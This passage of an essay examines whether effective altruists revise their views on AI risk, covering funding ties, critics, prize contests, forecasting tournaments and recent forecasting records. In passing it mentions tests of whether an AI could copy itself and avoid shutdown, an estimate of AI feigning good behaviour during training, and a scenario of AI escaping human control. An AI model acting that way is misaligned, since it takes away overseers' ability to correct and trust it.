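Elmore later approached the issue from the opposite direction. When she started campaigning for a pause in AI development, she found EAs afraid that protesting or speaking persuasively would damage their judgement. In *Scouts need soldiers for their work to be worth anything*, she pointed out that an army sends out scouts so that soldiers can use what they learn, and argued that a good scout whose report is ignored will fight to be heard. She said she had planned her campaign as a scout, then joined the protests as a soldier, and noticed no harm to her thinking.

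One commenter objected that other people had investigated just as carefully and concluded that a pause might backfire, so they were not refusing to march out of squeamishness about persuasion. Another noted that people can use information for many things besides persuasion. An animal campaigner sided with Elmore and wrote that some of the most resolute soldiers they knew were also the scouts they most admired.

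Elmore is right that someone can act on a conclusion and still have reached it honestly. It is harder to know when to stop acting on it. When Anima International reconsidered its carp campaign, its most experienced campaigners were the least persuaded by the new figures. A soldier's belief that they are still thinking clearly is weak evidence that they are, for the reason Van Nostrand gave about the doctor.

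Some of the reluctance Elmore met had little to do with truth-seeking. Potential protesters told her they feared looking "cringe", and one commenter admitted finding a protest embarrassing despite believing that such protests were among the best things anyone could do. In June 2025, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread she began in 2022, she accused EA of having a "serious courage problem". She thought people avoided talking plainly about the dangers of AI because they feared losing face with insiders and "legitimacy" with AI companies. If she is right about their motives, these people held back to protect their reputations, although they told her, and perhaps believed, that they were doing so to protect their judgement.

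## AI risk as a test of the principle

Elmore's accusation is hard to check because people get so little feedback on their beliefs about AI risk. Anima International could poll carp buyers within a season, and GiveWell can look for studies of whether deworming raises incomes, but nobody can run a trial of human extinction. Two people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20% and 0.1% may both die before anyone knows whether one will happen.

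Many EAs have built careers on AI safety, made most of their friends in the field and draw salaries from funders who consider it urgent. If they accepted an argument that the risk from AI is tiny, they could lose their jobs and friends.

### CEA's funder and its chief executive

In *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, Robinson acknowledged that most of CEA's funding came from the Open Philanthropy team that works on global catastrophic risks, chiefly those from new technologies. He thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare, and CEA had to make progress on measures its funders cared about to get more funding. CEA devoted its 2024 Bay Area conference to catastrophic risks partly because of its funder's priorities. So the tilt of its 2023 conferences towards existential risk is poor evidence of where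 open inquiry leads.

CEA also gave weight to the views of senior people in EA organisations, and Robinson worried that this created an echo chamber. CEA might survey such people at the Meta Coordination Forum and use the results to justify more emphasis on existential risk. It would then invite more people who work on existential risk, and the next survey would show even more support. He still rejected following surveys of the whole community instead, partly because members have not all thought equally hard about causes. He expected AI safety to go on getting the most attention.

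In the comments, a user called AGB quoted another user's analogy, in which a Center for Medical Studies gets about 80% of its money from a group interested only in cardiology. The center hires cardiologists, steers students towards cardiology and devotes a whole conference to it. Its students could conclude that cardiology is the most important field of medicine even if nobody there was dishonest.

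Robinson's own history is the best counterexample in his post. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety and failed. When he joined Open Philanthropy, attracted by its work on global health, he still saw AI safety as a delusion of privileged technologists whose theories made their own work seem important. He later came to take it very seriously, and by 2024 he was inclined to rank AI well above other existential risks.

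He moved towards a view he had despised, as the principle requires, but his account is almost as consistent with deference. He wrote that many hours of conversation with people who shared his values had made the difference, and it mattered to him that they were often vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor. Their values were a good reason to hear them out, but have no bearing on what AI systems will do. He did not name an argument that had persuaded him.

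### Critics of the field

Cremer and Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that existing ways of studying existential risk were not fit for purpose and might increase harm. They objected to loose definitions, weak tools for assessing risk and too little room for people with different values. They also warned that exceptional measures to prevent a catastrophe could themselves be dangerous.

Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom the authors had picked because they would be sceptical. By Cremer's account, many EAs engaged with the arguments and improved them, while others accused the authors of bad intentions. Some people, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, a later Forum essay, uses the episode to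 argue that the movement welcomes modest criticism but gives little funding to deeper criticism.

Cremer did not name the people who had opposed publication, so outsiders cannot check this part of her account. She also did not know whether funders would have punished anyone. But fear of a funder can silence people even if the funder would have welcomed their views, and several EAs privately thanked the authors for saying what they themselves would not dare to write. She noticed that the more a reviewer identified with EA, the worse they took the paper. Such reviewers may have known the literature better and found more to dispute, but that would not explain trying to block the paper.

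MacAskill replied in the thread that he was sorry about what happened and would be excited to fund in-depth criticism of EA and of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The Forum's $120,000 criticism contest followed in 2022. The contest addresses the complaint about money better than the complaint about careers, since winning a prize does not replace a grantmaker's goodwill.

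The philosopher David Thorstad has concentrated on the evidence. In a podcast interview, *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, he discussed the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He also described what he calls "regression to the inscrutable", the tendency of people concerned about existential risk to focus on the dangers that are hardest to assess. Asteroids have a measurable record and a low estimated risk, but AI has no such record, so a high estimate of its risk is harder to refute.

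His paper "High Risk, Low Reward" assumes, for the sake of argument, that the high estimates are correct. Suppose every century is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r* of ending humanity. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *fv*, however large *r* is. Even removing this century's risk entirely would add only one century's worth of value, because the next century would be as dangerous as before. Believers in a large AI risk usually reply that the danger is temporary and will fall sharply if humanity gets through it. That would make reducing the risk now far more valuable, but it is a second claim, about the distant future, and needs its own evidence.

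Another, more technical objection is that a single percentage hides how much is unknown. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that definitely has a star on one side and might have one on three others. It is reasonable to answer 1/6 when asked how confident you should be of rolling a star, and 4/6 when asked how far a star is possible. The gap comes from not knowing what is on those three sides, and CSET thinks most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance of this kind. Two people with estimates of 1% and 20% may be making different guesses about the same unknowns.

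Other critics worry about EA's ties to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an early investor. Karnofsky, who endorsed the 2017 guiding principles and co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. People with these ties may know the company unusually well, and many EAs supported it because they thought a safety-minded developer would do better than its rivals. But people with these ties would still find it awkward to conclude that Anthropic was making things worse, and Elmore's complaint about "legitimacy" with AI companies applies most strongly here.

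### Two prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI. It first published those views, including a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, would arrive by 2043. If AGI arrived by 2070, the fund estimated a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control. The largest prizes were for work that moved these estimates past thresholds the fund had announced in advance.

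With this contest, the funder came about as close as any has to staking money on its own open-mindedness. The staff would still have decided for themselves whether a critique persuaded them, but they could not have awarded it the top prize without changing their own estimate. FTX collapsed that November, before the deadline, and the contest ended before that commitment could be tested.

Open Philanthropy ran its own AI Worldviews Contest in 2023 and paid $225,000 to six entries. Most of the winners thought AGI was further away or less dangerous than many people in EA believed. One entry argued that long-term interest rates would have been higher if lenders expected AGI soon, because people who expect to be vastly richer or dead soon have less reason to save. Another put the chance that an AI would learn to feign good behaviour during training at under 1%. Unlike the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy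 did not promise payments for changing its estimates by a fixed amount. The contest shows that it was willing to pay for disagreement, but it has not publicly linked any revised probability or grant to the winning essays.

### Forecasters who could not persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a more direct test. From June to October 2022 it brought together 169 people for an Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants could earn money by persuading others.

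The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament in which the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. About 42% of the experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the tournament partly pitted the movement against outsiders.

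Some participants blamed the format. One had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted they had ever done so in a comment thread. Another spent 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast, waited over a week for feedback and had forgotten the reasoning by the time it came. More than half the experts dropped out.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offered the less flattering explanation that people may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so when events were too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between their short-run and long-run forecasts is only weak evidence of bias, though, because someone could sincerely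 believe that the danger starts once AI is much more capable.

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks with eleven experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in EA had suggested the worried experts. These were the median answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*:

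| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Many participants did not attribute the small changes in their estimates to the arguments they had heard. But each group could summarise the other's case well, which showed that they had understood it.

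The groups also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would arrive by 2030 and change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would become somewhat less worried if years of progress passed without one. Yet the institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 points.

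### Why open-minded people might still disagree

Most of the disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is difficult, while the concerned group began with what happened to large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. Evidence that both sides accept does not settle which comparison to start from. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe similar difficulty finding any middle ground between their own view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly escapes human control.

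Percentages also make some changes of mind look smaller than they are. Suppose both groups see evidence that is ten times more likely if AI will cause a catastrophe than if it won't. Someone who started at 0.1% should move to about 1%, and someone who started at 25% should move to about 77%. The gap between them would triple even though both had responded correctly. In the study, the sceptics' median odds rose by a factor of 1.2, while the concerned group's fell by a factor of 1.33. Measured in odds, the sceptics' rise of 0.02 percentage points and the concerned group's fall of five points are similar in size, and both are small.

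Scholars in other fields who collaborate with their opponents often end up in the same position. Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed people who had tried such collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025). About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group came away with a better understanding of when each theory holds.

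One Forum commenter suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because predicting a break with history takes more argument than predicting more of the same. Another replied that this was probably true, but that the stalemate should still worry the concerned group more, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade clever people with good track records. The second commenter also thought the concerned group had a stronger temptation to keep its view, since AI safety researchers may be some of the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising a risk estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

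The suspicion of bias is reasonable, but it applies to both groups. For each, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Giving weight to peers' views in this way can be a sensible use of their judgement, or it can be deference. The argument from track records depends on whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to AI.

### The pace of AI since 2022

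The superforecasters did badly on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions that had been settled by the time it was written. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts 24.6%. But the two groups were almost equally accurate overall, and both were too optimistic about green technology. Accurate short-term forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than inaccurate ones.

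The institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Respondents estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for events. Critics on the Forum pointed out that this is different from the probability of each scenario. A respondent might be certain that AI will progress slowly and still expect a quarter of the panel to call its progress rapid. The institute corrected its description of the forecasts in both its report and its Forum post, *Introducing LEAP*, but left the forecasts unchanged. One of the critics thanked it publicly. One critic also raised the more basic objection that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, which left no suitable option for people who expected much less.

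By spring 2026 the panel had raised its estimate of AI's impact. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), respondents rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The people who had most underestimated AI changed their views the most. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

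They were probably still too cautious about the near future. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, but in October 2026 he wrote that it seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem the month before.

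Todd traced his errors to two habits. He had forecast a rate between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and he had treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step rather than a doubling. He wrote that he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

"Almost everyone" is a little too strong for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, close to the actual 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on most other tests, but missed by 20 points on a cybersecurity test. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, those forecasters were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

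This record supports the people who expected fast progress, many of whom were EAs, but it gives much less support to their estimates of catastrophe. Both sides of the 2023 collaboration put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%, though one side still thought an existential catastrophe before then very unlikely. In the 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive overall. Faster progress does matter to the risk, since when asked to assume AGI by 2070, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI, from an original estimate of only 0.38%.

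Accuracy is also a poor measure of openness. Someone who decided in 2022 that AI would advance quickly, and ignored every argument afterwards, would have a better record by now than a superforecaster who revised carefully from a low starting point. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) provides some better evidence because it tracks changes in prominent forecasters' dates for AGI. In 2025 Todd was the only one who moved his date earlier. Between January and April 2026 everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. These forecasters revise in both directions, including towards later, less alarming dates. They also tend to revise at the same time, which could mean they were responding to the same evidence or to each other.
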